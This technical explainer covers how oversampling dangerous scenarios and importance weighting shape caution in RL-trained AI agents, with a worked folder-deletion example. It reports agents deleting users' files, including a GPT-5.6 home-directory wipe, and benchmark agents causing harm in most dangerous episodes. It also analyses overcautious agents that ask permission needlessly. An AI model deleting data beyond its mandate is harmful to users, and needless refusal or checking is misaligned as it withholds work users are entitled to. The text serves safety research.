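# Oversampling High-Stakes Scenarios and Importance Reweighting in Agent Training

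## Why training mixes contain so little danger, and what oversampling does

Oversampling in AI agent training means giving a type of situation a larger share of the training than it has in real use. Developers do this mainly for high-stakes situations, in which one wrong move does serious and permanent damage. These situations are rare in ordinary work, so an agent trained only on ordinary work hardly ever encounters them. Oversampling gives the agent more practice with them, but it also makes danger look more common than it is, which causes most of the technique's problems.

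### Agents, episodes and the update

A language model on its own only produces text. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, such as by running code or messaging other agents. If a chatbot gives bad advice about disk space, a person still has to type the destructive command, but an agent can run it directly. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* covers the investor Matt Shumer's report that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted most of the files in his home directory during a cleanup task.

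An episode is one complete attempt at a task, in which the agent reads the request, then calls tools and reads their results until it stops. A reward is a number that scores the episode. The policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything the agent has seen so far. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, and θ denotes its billions of adjustable parameters. Reinforcement learning adjusts θ to increase the average reward per episode.

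The words "on average" hide a choice. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) makes it explicit by writing the objective as an average over a training distribution. With D for that distribution, x for a scenario from it, τ for an episode and R for the reward, the objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(\tau)\big]$$

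The training mix, D, is the distribution of scenarios from which the developer draws the agent's episodes. The deployment distribution is the distribution of scenarios the agent encounters in real use, and it need not match D.

To improve J, a training program needs to know which way to move θ. It cannot sum over every possible episode, but Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, retrace a way round this that dates from 1992. An algebraic identity turns the gradient of J into an average over episodes that the agent has actually played:

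$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here s_t is what the agent observed at step t and a_t is the action it took. Each term in the sum is the direction in parameter space that makes that action more likely. Multiplying by the reward strengthens the actions of episodes that went well and weakens those of episodes that went badly. In practice, the training program estimates this policy-gradient update from a batch of hundreds or thousands of episodes, takes a small step, and runs a new batch.

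The probability of an episode also depends on how the developer picked the scenario and how the tools responded, but neither depends on θ, so both drop out of the sum. The training mix therefore affects the update only through which episodes end up in the batch, and a kind of situation that is missing from the batch contributes nothing to the step.

Many current systems use a variant called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which runs the same request many times and scores each attempt against the group's average.

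### What developers put in the mix

The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from JetBrains, breaks down one mix of about 260,000 training prompts: 23% mathematics, 22% code, 19% instruction following, 14% agentic tool use, 13% reasoning puzzles and 9% general knowledge. No category covers safety or dangerous actions. After reinforcement learning on this mix, the model's harmful-response rate on the benchmark HarmBench rose from 8.4% to 23.1%. HarmBench measures compliance with malicious requests, so the rise is at best weak evidence about accidents during legitimate tasks. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) does include safety among the subjects of 21 training environments, and its *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists safety alongside subjects such as terminal use and long-document questions.

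These categories reflect what is easy to collect and grade. JetBrains chose prompts whose answers a program can check. Records of real use would not supply much danger either, since only 0.8% of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled looked irreversible. Even an irreversible action may be as harmless as emailing a customer. Someone has to build dangerous scenarios on purpose, which is slow. *TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used one AI model to write such scenarios and another to review them. The reviewer rejected 515 of 1,279 training drafts, and about half of those rejections were because the supposed catastrophe was reversible.

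Some developers build high-stakes scenarios for training. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes agents trained on Agent-SafetyBench, a set of roughly 2,000 tasks designed to elicit safety-critical decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports a narrower intervention. The company had noticed its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made while they were working, so it added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during training and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone.

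### The folder example

A user asks an agent to free disk space. The agent finds a large folder of what look like leftover files, and it can either delete the folder or check with the user first. The folder is junk in 999 out of 1,000 deployment episodes, and in the other one it holds the only copy of live data.

The reward for checking is −1, whatever the folder holds, because a check interrupts the user and delays the work. The reward is 0 for deleting junk and −200 for deleting the live data.

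The numbers are invented, but the structure is familiar to people who build agents. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex warns that an instruction as plain as "clean the folder" can hide a command that wipes data. Dong and colleagues built the SafeTask benchmark from 1,295 tasks with this structure. In one task, the agent must retire three old price tables from a company's data warehouse. Nothing depends on the tables in nine episodes out of ten, but in the tenth, a nightly job still uses them and they hold the only copy of 1,126 prices. The request, context and tool descriptions are identical in both cases, so the agent can only find out which case it is in by checking.

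### How rarely a natural batch contains danger

The base rate p is the share of deployment episodes that are dangerous. In the folder example, p = 0.001. Dong and colleagues train on batches of 512 episodes (16 requests with 32 attempts at each). If the training mix matches deployment, a batch of this size contains 512 × 0.001 ≈ 0.51 dangerous episodes on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.999 to the power 512, or about 60%.

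So in six updates out of ten, the agent gets no information about live data. These updates also make checking less likely, because in a batch containing only junk, every deletion earns 0 and every check earns −1. When a batch contains a single −200, that one episode can outweigh everything else the agent did if the program uses the plain policy-gradient formula.

Even a whole training run contains few dangerous episodes. Dong and colleagues trained on 20 or 40 such batches, depending on the benchmark, which comes to 10,240 or 20,480 episodes. At a rate of one in a thousand, the agent would encounter live data about 10 or 20 times, and it would learn from those encounters only if it sometimes deleted and sometimes checked. The dangerous episodes are spread even less evenly across batches if the danger is part of the request, so that all 32 attempts at a request share it. The average per batch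 stays at 0.51, but more than 98% of batches contain no dangerous episodes and the rest contain at least 32.

Larger batches contain more dangerous episodes, but in the same proportion. Each Mellum2 update uses 4,096 episodes. If 14% of them involve agentic tool use, as in the overall mix, that is about 570 episodes. A danger that occurs in one in a thousand of those would appear an average of 0.57 times per update, about as often as in the smaller batch. For each additional dangerous episode, the developer would have to run, on average, another 999 ordinary ones.

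### Two effects of one change

The obvious remedy is to train on an enriched mix, in which dangerous scenarios are more common than in deployment. In the folder example, let q = 0.2, where q is their share of the mix. A batch of 512 then contains about 102 dangerous episodes. This gives the agent two hundred times as much practice with live data, while the number of ordinary episodes falls only from about 511 to 410.

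The enrichment factor k measures the size of the change as a ratio of odds:

$$k = \frac{q/(1-q)}{p/(1-p)} = \frac{0.2/0.8}{0.001/0.999} \approx 250$$

The value of k is slightly above 200, the plain ratio of shares, because enrichment also makes ordinary episodes scarcer. The published example closest to the folder uses much milder enrichment. On two of their three benchmarks, Dong and colleagues set the rate of danger at 10% in deployment and 40% in training, so k = 6.

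The developer oversamples rare events to give the agent practice with them. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, showed how much this can help. They studied events that occur regardless of what the agent does, such as a failed link in a telecommunications network, and assumed a simulator in which they could raise the event's probability. In one test the event had a natural probability of 0.001 per step, so a learner needed 2,300 steps for a 90% chance of seeing it once. Their method produced better estimates than the conventional one, even when the conventional method got 2,300 steps for each step of theirs. In these experiments they estimated how well a fixed policy would do and did not train a better one, but training has the same bottleneck, because a learner cannot include an event in its averages until the event has happened.

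Practice also teaches an agent what live data looks like. A folder that a program wrote to a minute ago needs different handling from one that nobody has touched for three years, and an agent that has seen live data only ten times has had little chance to learn this.

The same change alters the frequency of danger that the agent learns from, because the update averages rewards over the training mix and the agent never observes p itself. Suppose for now that folders with live data look exactly like the others. Average reward then favours checking only if the penalty for a check is no more than the probability of danger times the loss (Dong et al.). In deployment that product is 0.001 × 200 = 0.2, well below the penalty of 1 for a check, so deleting without checking is better on average. In the enriched mix it is 0.2 × 200 = 40, so checking is much better. An agent that learned to check from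 this mix would lose 1,000 in reward to checks over 1,000 deployment episodes to avoid an expected loss of 200.

The rewards are the same in both calculations. The developer oversampled danger to get more examples of it, but this also taught the agent to expect danger one time in five.

Agents can practice on many dangerous episodes without being trained as if danger were that common. Frank and colleagues, and later Dong and colleagues, did this with importance weights, which reduce each oversampled episode's influence on the update. The newer experiment shows how much the effective frequency matters. It used CAPE-Bench, a set of tasks in which a hidden fact decides whether an action breaks the rules. Danger appeared in 40% of training episodes, but the weights kept the effective rate at 10%. The researchers set the reward penalty for checking so that, at 10%, acting directly earned slightly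 more on average. After training with ordinary GRPO, the three models caused harm in 86 to 99% of dangerous episodes, up from 31 to 51% before training. The extra practice did not make them careful because checking lowered the average reward they were trained to maximize.

### Rare situations and rare mistakes

The probability that an agent does harm in an episode is the probability that it gets into a dangerous situation times the probability that it then does the wrong thing. An accident rate of one in 10,000 episodes could come from a situation that arises once in 1,000 episodes and that the agent mishandles one time in ten, or from one that arises in every episode and that the agent mishandles one time in 10,000.

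Dangerous situations are rare in SafeTask, but before reinforcement learning the models usually caused harm when they encountered one. About 12% of episodes contain danger, and the three models caused harm in 79 to 92% of those. The wording may partly explain these high rates, since two of the models received a closing instruction to use as few tool calls as possible. The third model did not receive that instruction and still caused harm in 85% of the dangerous episodes.

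GPT-5.6's file deletions look like the opposite case, where the mistake is rare even though the danger is always present. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), explained that most often the model was running with full access and no sandbox (an enclosure that limits which files a program can touch). It tried to point the variable that names the user's home directory to a temporary directory, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. OpenAI called such deletions extremely rare, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, but every session with full access and no sandbox has a home directory to lose.

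Oversampling makes a rare situation more common in training. If one folder in 1,000 holds live data, a developer can raise that to one in five. If every episode is already dangerous, the share cannot go any higher, and the developer has to provoke the mistake directly or put the agent in a sandbox where it can do no damage.

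## When oversampling changes an agent's behaviour and when it does not

So far, we have assumed that folders with live data look exactly like junk. Real folders have names, dates and access logs, and an agent that reads these often has a good idea of what it is about to delete. This limits the effect of oversampling. If an agent learns the best possible policy for its training mix, making danger more common in the mix changes its behaviour only when the agent cannot be sure from its observations whether danger is present.

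### How much evidence the agent needs before it checks

Deleting a folder leads to an average loss of 200 × P(danger), and checking always leads to a loss of 1. The agent should therefore check when P(danger) exceeds 1/200 (0.005), or odds of 1 to 199.

P(danger) depends on what the agent sees and on how common danger is. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, has an odds form that separates the two. For an observation o,

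$$\frac{P(\text{danger}\mid o)}{P(\text{no danger}\mid o)} = \frac{P(o\mid \text{danger})}{P(o\mid \text{no danger})}\times\frac{P(\text{danger})}{P(\text{no danger})}$$

The last fraction is the odds of danger before the agent looks at the folder. The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio, L, which is how many times more probable the observation is when danger is present than when it is absent. Suppose half of all folders with live data carry a production label, and one junk folder in 1,000 carries one by mistake. The label then has an L of 0.5/0.001 = 500.

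Oversampling multiplies the starting odds by k and leaves L alone, as long as dangerous folders look the same in training as in deployment. (If a developer gives every dangerous folder a suspiciously tidy name, the agent learns a clue that real folders lack.) The starting odds are 1 to 999 in deployment and 1 to 4 in the enriched mix. The agent should check when L times these odds exceeds 1/199, which gives two thresholds:

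$$L_{\text{deployment}} > \frac{1/199}{1/999} \approx 5 \qquad\qquad L_{\text{enriched}} > \frac{1/199}{1/4} \approx 0.02$$

An agent that is optimal for deployment checks a folder only when L is above about 5, while an agent that is optimal for the enriched mix checks whenever L is above about 0.02. The two agents act differently only on folders with L between those thresholds, which differ by a factor of k, or about 250.

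The argument extends to any set of actions and rewards. For an agent that sees one observation and then acts, the average reward over a mix is

$$J = \sum_o P_{\text{mix}}(o)\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{mix}}\big[R \mid o, a(o)\big]$$

where a(o) is the action the policy assigns to observation o. The policy can assign a different action to each observation, so the best policy maximizes every term of the sum separately. The factor P_mix(o) affects how much an observation counts towards the total, but not which action is best after it. The mix can influence that choice only through the probability of danger inside the expectation. If an observation occurs only in dangerous episodes, that probability is 1 in any mix that contains the observation. If it occurs only in safe episodes, the probability is 0. Either way, the best action is the same in every such mix. Only a probability strictly between 0 and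 1 can move when the developer changes the mix, and a probability between 0 and 1 is what ambiguity means here.

An agent that learns which action earns more after each observation ends up acting as if the training mix were its prior belief about the world, and it does not need to know Bayes' rule to do so. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why for agents that train on many related tasks. Among the training episodes in which the agent sees an old unlabelled folder, the share in which the folder holds live data equals the probability of live data that Bayes' rule gives for that mix.

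### Three folders

The table applies the rule to three folders, with invented but plausible likelihood ratios.

| What the agent sees | L | Chance of live data in deployment | Chance of live data in the enriched mix | Best action in deployment | Best action in the enriched mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A folder labelled as production data | 500 | 33% | 99% | Check | Check |
| A folder the agent made a minute ago | 0.001 | 0.0001% | 0.025% | Delete | Delete |
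| An old folder with no label | 1 | 0.1% | 20% | Delete | Check |

Enrichment raises the chance that the labelled folder holds live data from one in three to near certainty, but both figures are far above 0.5%, so the agent checks either way. The chance for the folder it has just made stays far below 0.5% in both mixes, so the agent deletes that folder without asking.

Oversampling changes the agent's behaviour only for the old folder. In this example, age and a missing label are equally common among junk and live data, so they don't help the agent tell the two apart, and it relies on how often danger occurred in training.

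Ambiguity is necessary for a change in behaviour but not sufficient. The labelled folder is ambiguous too, since two out of three such folders in deployment are junk, yet oversampling doesn't change how the agent treats it. Still, behaviour changes over a wide range, from observations that are 50 times more typical of junk to ones that are five times more typical of live data. Milder enrichment narrows this range. With k = 6, the factor Dong and colleagues used on two of their benchmarks, the lower threshold would be about 0.84. The old folder would still be just inside the range, with a 0.6% chance of live data against the 0.5% that justifies a check.

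People who search for rare targets show a similar pattern. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which a target appeared in as few as 2% of trials or as many as 50%. When targets were rarer, searchers missed a larger share of them but also raised fewer false alarms. A higher threshold for saying "present" would explain both changes, while a loss of skill would not explain the drop in false alarms. More frequent targets have the opposite effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, and the only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, which also raised false alarms.

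### Covariate shift and black ice

A related problem in statistics is covariate shift, in which inputs occur with different frequencies in training and in use, while the right answer for each input stays the same. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that, with enough data, a model needs no correction for this shift if it is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between inputs and answers. If the model is misspecified, it is best to weight each sample by how common its input is in the target population relative to the training data. At moderate sample sizes, the best weights lie between equal weights and these full weights.

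Oversampling a danger that the agent can see produces covariate shift in this sense. If a production label always meant live data, oversampling would make labelled folders more common in training, but checking them would still be right. A flexible agent with enough training would therefore need no correction. Shimodaira's result does not extend to the old unlabelled folder, because the right answer there depends on the mix of scenarios.

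*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to features the agent cannot see. The paper studied curricula, training methods that choose scenarios to help the agent learn, and called the resulting mismatch between training and deployment "curriculum-induced covariate shift". In its example of a self-driving car, black ice is rare and hard to spot, so a good curriculum includes more of it than real roads do. The car may then learn to assume ice everywhere and drive slowly even in fair weather.

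Their formal condition concerns a hidden parameter z, such as whether the road ahead is icy, and a history h, which is everything the agent has observed and done so far. The value of following policy π from h onwards, at deployment frequencies, is

$$V_{\text{dep}}(\pi\mid h)\;\propto\;\sum_z P_{\text{dep}}(z)\,P(h\mid z)\,V(\pi\mid h,z)$$

The value under the curriculum has the same form, with P_mix(z) in place of P_dep(z). Jiang and colleagues call the shift problematic if, for some history, different policies maximize the two values.

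The shift is harmless at a given history if the history leaves only one possible z and training and deployment share support, meaning that the same values of z can occur in both. P(h | z) is then zero for every value of z except the true one, so the sum has only one nonzero term. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) explains that the frequency of z then only multiplies this term by a positive constant, which cannot change which policy is best. If the history leaves several values of z possible, their relative frequencies matter and the best policy may change. The folder rule is the case where z has two values, junk and live data.

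The condition also explains why some curricula don't cause this problem. If a robot can always see its current goal, the developer can change the selection of training goals over time and skew it as much as they like. For hidden parameters, Jiang and colleagues propose a correction called SAMPLR, which trains the agent on simulated outcomes drawn at deployment frequencies.

### Whether agents learn the optimal policy

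All of this assumes that the agent has learned the best policy for its training mix. Agents come close in simple settings. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared trained agents with ideal Bayesian ones on prediction tasks and on bandits, which are repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs. The trained and ideal agents behaved alike and had similar internal computations. However, in a harder, partially observed task in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025), agents learned the optimal policy only if they had additional modules for prediction.

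*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) reports a result for language-model agents that is more worrying for the theory. The agent had to extract an answer from a data file of unknown format. The file's name hinted at the format, and the most likely guess for each formatting attribute was right about 67% of the time. The agent could test the format first or run its code straight away, and the relative penalties for the two varied. After reinforcement learning, an agent based on Qwen3-8B tested first every time, whatever the penalties. The hints could be learned, since a separate network with only 4.4 million parameters learned them in one pass through the training data.

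Qwen3-8B could use probabilities stated in its prompt but had trouble learning them from training. In a toy problem where the agent had to find a prize in one of three boxes, it followed the optimal policy 94% of the time when the prompt gave the probabilities and 23% of the time when the prompt left them out.

Oversampling can change the behaviour of an agent with one fixed habit even when the right action is clear. If the agent has to treat all folders alike, deleting everything is better when fewer than 0.5% of folders hold live data, and checking everything is better above that. Raising that share from p = 0.001 to q = 0.2 would then make the agent ask permission to delete a folder it created a minute ago.

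### Limited capacity and shared parameters

The proof let the policy choose an action for each observation separately. A real network uses the same parameters for every observation, so an update that makes the agent check one old folder also makes it somewhat more likely to check similar ones.

Research on weighting in classifiers also applies to oversampling, because giving an example a larger weight in the training objective has the same average effect as showing it more often. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) analyses linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary. If a straight boundary can separate the classes perfectly, training approaches the same boundary whatever the weights, which change only the speed. If the classes overlap, the weights determine where the boundary settles. This is similar to the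 ambiguity result, with overlap in place of ambiguity. But overlap depends on the model as well as the data, since a larger network may easily separate classes that a straight line cannot.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained larger networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to how many test images were classified as dogs. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports that the effect of weighting fades in the same way.

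Two further findings from Byrd and Lipton make this less reassuring for agents. When they removed some images of one class instead of changing its weight, the network's predictions shifted towards the other class, and compensating weights did not shift them back. Building new dangerous scenarios also changes the number of distinct examples, so this experiment is arguably a closer parallel to an enriched mix than reweighting is.

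They also flipped 5% of the training labels at random, so an image no longer fully determined its label. The weights still made little difference, because the network could fit every training image, including the mislabeled ones. An agent that trains repeatedly on the same few hundred folders could similarly memorize which of them hold live data. The old folder would then be ambiguous in deployment but not in training, and the thresholds above would no longer predict what the agent does with it.

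*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) gives indirect evidence that caution spreads across situations in language-model agents. Plaut trained four models on a benchmark of 144 simulated tasks, including one in which a user with an almost full disk asks for files to be deleted. Across all training configurations, models that scored higher on safety scored lower on helpfulness (R² = 0.77). Gathering information and then offering the user clear options usually did well on both, but the models did not learn this strategy even though the training data contained examples of it. They seem to have become more cautious or less cautious in general, rather than better at telling situations apart. Plaut trained on pairs of better and worse attempts and did not vary how common dangerous situations were, so the experiment shows only that such spreading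 is plausible.

### Training that stops early

With unlimited training, an agent approaches the optimal policy. Developers stop well before that, so the training mix still affects clear cases as well. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, the influence of the weights on separable data shrinks extremely slowly, in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps. Byrd and Lipton saw this slow decline when they trained BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases. Developers typically train BERT for three or four passes through the data, but with the more extreme weights its predictions took over 100 passes to settle.

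Oversampling helps the developer in clear cases. A folder with live data and a production label appears in about one in 2,000 deployment episodes. A run of 20 batches of 512 episodes would contain about five of these folders at the natural rate and about 1,000 in the enriched mix. The optimal policy under both mixes is to check, but an agent that has seen only five examples may not have learned to do so.

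The agent's starting habits make this more likely. Plaut tested 19 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and found that all of them typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. Five examples may do little to change this habit.

### Situations missing from the mix

Suppose a backup program starts saving files to a folder that the agent made a minute ago. If every such folder in training was junk, the agent has learned that its own folders are always safe to delete, and training on more old folders with live data will not correct this. In terms of the formal condition, training and deployment do not share support. Jiang and colleagues warn that a policy can be suboptimal in any situation that occurs in deployment but never in training. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) states the same limit for its own theory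 of agents that learn from a distribution of environments.

Leaving out the safe cases causes a different problem. If a developer trains only on folders with live data, q is 1, so the odds of danger are infinite before the agent looks at anything. No finite evidence of safety can lower them, so the best policy for that training mix is to check every folder.

### Looking before acting

An agent can often resolve ambiguity by itself. Suppose it can read a folder's access log, which shows whether the data is live, for a penalty of 0.5. If the folder is junk, the agent deletes it. If the data is live, the agent checks with the user, which adds a penalty of 1. The expected total penalty is therefore 0.5 + P(danger).

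For the old unlabelled folder in deployment, this comes to about 0.5, against 0.2 for deleting the folder unread. In the enriched mix it comes to 0.7, against 1 for checking with the user and 40 for deleting. So the agent that is optimal for deployment deletes the folder without reading the log, while the agent that is optimal for the enriched mix reads the log first. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the log shows junk and both agents delete the folder, but the second agent has incurred a loss of 0.5 by reading the log.

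If reading the log carries a penalty of only 0.1, both agents read it, since 0.101 is less than 0.2, and enrichment does not change how they handle this folder. This fits Jiang and colleagues' remark that harmful shifts can arise when reducing uncertainty carries a high penalty.

Enrichment can also make an agent inspect less. If reading the log carries a penalty of 0.5, agents trained on the two mixes no longer treat the labelled folder the same way. At a 33% chance of live data, reading the log first brings an average penalty of 0.83, which is lower than the penalty for going straight to the user. At 99% the average rises to about 1.5, so the agent from the enriched mix, already almost sure of danger, has little to gain from the log and asks the user without reading it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) gives the principle behind both results, that information has no value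 to an agent that would do the same thing whatever it found out.

Reinforcement learning changes how much language-model agents inspect. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes a task with 14 options that an agent can pay to examine. In one example, the model chose the same option before and after training. Before training, it examined all 14 at a cost of 134 and finished with a net value of −40.71. After training, it examined eight at a cost of 27 and finished with 66.29.

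The frequency of targets also affects how much people inspect. In the baggage-screening research, searchers looked at fewer objects per image when targets were rarer. Comparing two agents only by which folders they delete would miss such a difference, so developers should also count how often each agent looks and asks.

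## Oversampling as an implicit choice of costs

A developer who wants an agent to check old folders before deleting them could raise the penalty for a wrongful deletion and leave the training mix unchanged. Oversampling dangerous episodes by a factor of k has much the same effect without changing the reward function. It acts like multiplying every reward in those episodes by k, not just the penalty.

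### The exchange rate

For a given policy, let R_d be the average reward in dangerous episodes and R_s the average reward in safe ones. The average reward over the enriched mix is then

$$J_{\text{mix}} = q R_d + (1-q) R_s = \frac{1-q}{1-p}\Big[\,p\,(k R_d) + (1-p) R_s\Big]$$

The expression in square brackets is the average reward in deployment with every reward in dangerous episodes multiplied by k. The factor in front, about 0.8 in the folder example, makes every update slightly smaller but cannot change which policy is best. Training on the enriched mix is therefore the same optimization problem as training at deployment frequencies with those rewards multiplied by k.

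When the folder holds live data, deleting it costs 200 and checking costs 1, so the net cost of deleting is 199. Enrichment raises these costs to 49,950 and about 250, for a net cost of about 49,700. Checking is then worthwhile when the odds of live data exceed 1 to 49,700. In deployment, the odds for an old unlabelled folder are 1 to 999, which is above that threshold, so the agent checks.

Oversampling is not quite the same as raising the deletion penalty, because it also increases the penalties for checking. With oversampling, the penalty of 0.5 for reading the access log counts as 125 in a dangerous episode, so the agent asks the user about a folder with a production label without reading the log first. If only the deletion penalty were multiplied by 250, the agent would still read the log first, as it does in deployment.

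Oversampling scales up task rewards as well as penalties, which limits what it can fix. Suppose a server is about to run out of space and the reward for freeing it at once is 300. Deleting live data then earns 300 − 200 = 100, while checking earns −1. Multiplying both by k doesn't change which is larger (at k = 250 they become 25,000 and −250), so an agent that knows the data is live will delete it at every value of k unless the reward is changed.

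### Elkan's theorem for classifiers

Research on classifiers reached the same equivalence much earlier. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, considered a program that sorts examples into two classes when the two kinds of mistake have different costs. Let "positive" mean live data, and let c_FP, c_FN, c_TP and c_TN be the costs of a false alarm, a miss, a correct alarm and a correct all-clear. Predicting "positive" is best when its probability is at least

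$$p^* = \frac{c_{FP}-c_{TN}}{(c_{FP}-c_{TN})+(c_{FN}-c_{TP})} = \frac{1}{1+199} = 0.005$$

These numbers come from the folder example. A miss costs 200 but counts as 199 because a correct alarm also costs 1. Elkan warns that people easily make the mistake of measuring different costs from different baselines.

Many learning programs ignore costs and simply maximize accuracy, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. Elkan proved how to make a program with threshold p₀ behave as if its threshold were p*. The developer multiplies the number of negative training examples by

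$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\cdot\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

With p₀ = 0.5, the factor is 1/199. Deployment has 999 junk folders for each folder with live data, so the right training set has about five junk folders for each live one. The enriched mix has four, which would be nearly ideal for a classifier that maximizes accuracy, because only the mix would reflect the costs. The agent's reward already includes the cost of 200, so training on the enriched mix counts the same danger twice.

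Ling and Sheng (2008) write in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that doubling the prior probability of the rare class has the same effect as doubling the cost of missing it or halving the cost of a false alarm. In *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*, Maloof found a similar equivalence in practice. Resampling the data, moving the threshold and changing the costs all produced classifiers on the same ROC curve, which plots the share of real cases caught against the share of other cases wrongly flagged.

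Elkan nevertheless advised against resampling, arguing that it has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree learners. He recommended training on the data as given, then applying the costs to the classifier's probabilities. That advice is hard to follow with an agent, which outputs actions rather than a probability of danger. The costs have to enter during training, through the reward or the mix of training scenarios.

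### Whether to put caution in the reward or in the mix

The main argument for setting the cost in the reward is that people can read it there. A reviewer who sees −200 for a wrongful deletion can ask whether that figure is sensible. Nobody can read the implied cost of 49,700 off a list of training scenarios, and calculating it requires the base rate, which the developer may not know. If live data turned up in one folder in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the same enriched mix would imply a net cost of about 497,000. The implied cost also changes whenever a team adds dangerous scenarios for another reason, such as giving the agent more practice.

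The argument for the enriched mix is that it keeps rewards small. If a developer kept the natural mix and raised the deletion penalty to 49,950, most batches would still contain no live data, and in many of the rest a single episode would outweigh everything else. The enriched mix spreads the same emphasis over about 102 dangerous episodes per batch, none of which scores below −200. The average objective is nearly the same in both set-ups, but updates are much steadier with the enriched mix.

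Some evidence suggests that severe scoring hurts learning. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) trained a vision-language model to drive on a benchmark whose score drops to zero after any serious violation, such as a collision or leaving the drivable area. Training directly on that score with GRPO lowered it from 0.651 to 0.612 in real scenes. This tested all-or-nothing scoring more than large penalties, but a batch dominated by one value of −49,950 has a similar problem because it contains little information about anything else.

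Girgis and colleagues raised the score to 0.774 by requiring the model to satisfy each safety rule in 99% of episodes. A multiplier on each violation rose while the model missed this target and fell once the model met it. *SafeDojo* (2026), on robot control, uses the same method because a fixed penalty makes the outcome sensitive to a hand-picked weight.

A target harm rate is easy to audit, but it also depends on the mix. A 1% harm rate in the enriched mix corresponds to harm in 5% of dangerous episodes and 0.005% of deployment episodes. It is probably cleanest to state the real costs in the reward and enrich the mix only to give the agent more practice with dangerous episodes, using importance weights to cancel the change in frequency.

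### How group normalization cancels a larger penalty

The equivalence assumes that a larger penalty produces a larger update. With GRPO it often does not. For a group of G attempts at the same request, GRPO gives each attempt an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The advantage replaces the reward in the policy-gradient update. Dividing by the standard deviation weakens the penalty. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the simplest case, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference between the rewards. If one attempt checks and the other deletes live data, their advantages are +1 and −1 whether the penalty is 200 or 50,000.

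The same happens in larger groups if all attempts face the same folder. Suppose 8 of 32 attempts check and 24 delete. If the data is live, each check gets an advantage of +1.73 and each deletion gets −0.58. If the folder is junk, only the signs change. The two groups therefore update the agent equally strongly, even though deleting live data is 199 times as bad as checking junk.

After the division, only the frequency of each kind of group still affects what the agent learns. It learns to check a folder only if more than half of the groups with similar folders hold live data, so its threshold is 50% instead of 0.5%. If trained at natural frequencies, it would delete folders with a production label, since only a third of them hold live data, at an average loss of 67 each. If trained on the enriched mix, it checks when the likelihood ratio L exceeds 4, which is close to the best threshold for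 deployment, 5. The mix now accounts for the costs, as in Elkan's theorem, so they are no longer counted twice. But removing the division later while keeping the mix would lower the agent's threshold for L from 4 to 0.02.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this behaviour in a task with the same structure. They trained models to state the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, with one outcome shared by each group. In a synthetic test, models trained with GRPO stated the lowest available probability whenever the true one was below 0.5 and the highest whenever it was above. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.24, and removing the division cut it to 0.002. When Qwen3-4B predicted the results of gene-editing experiments, the same change cut the gap from 0.29 to 0.04. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 hardly changed in either test,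 as expected if the division pulls every decision towards that threshold.

A group in which every attempt does the same thing contributes nothing to training. If all 32 attempts delete the live data, each scores exactly the group's average, so every advantage is zero, however large the penalty. An agent that checks 1% of the time would produce such a group in 72% of its dangerous requests. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, analysed these groups in mathematics training and put their rate at 44% for groups of eight on a large problem set. Adding dangerous scenarios gives the agent more chances to produce a mixed group, which a larger penalty cannot do.

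### When danger varies within a group

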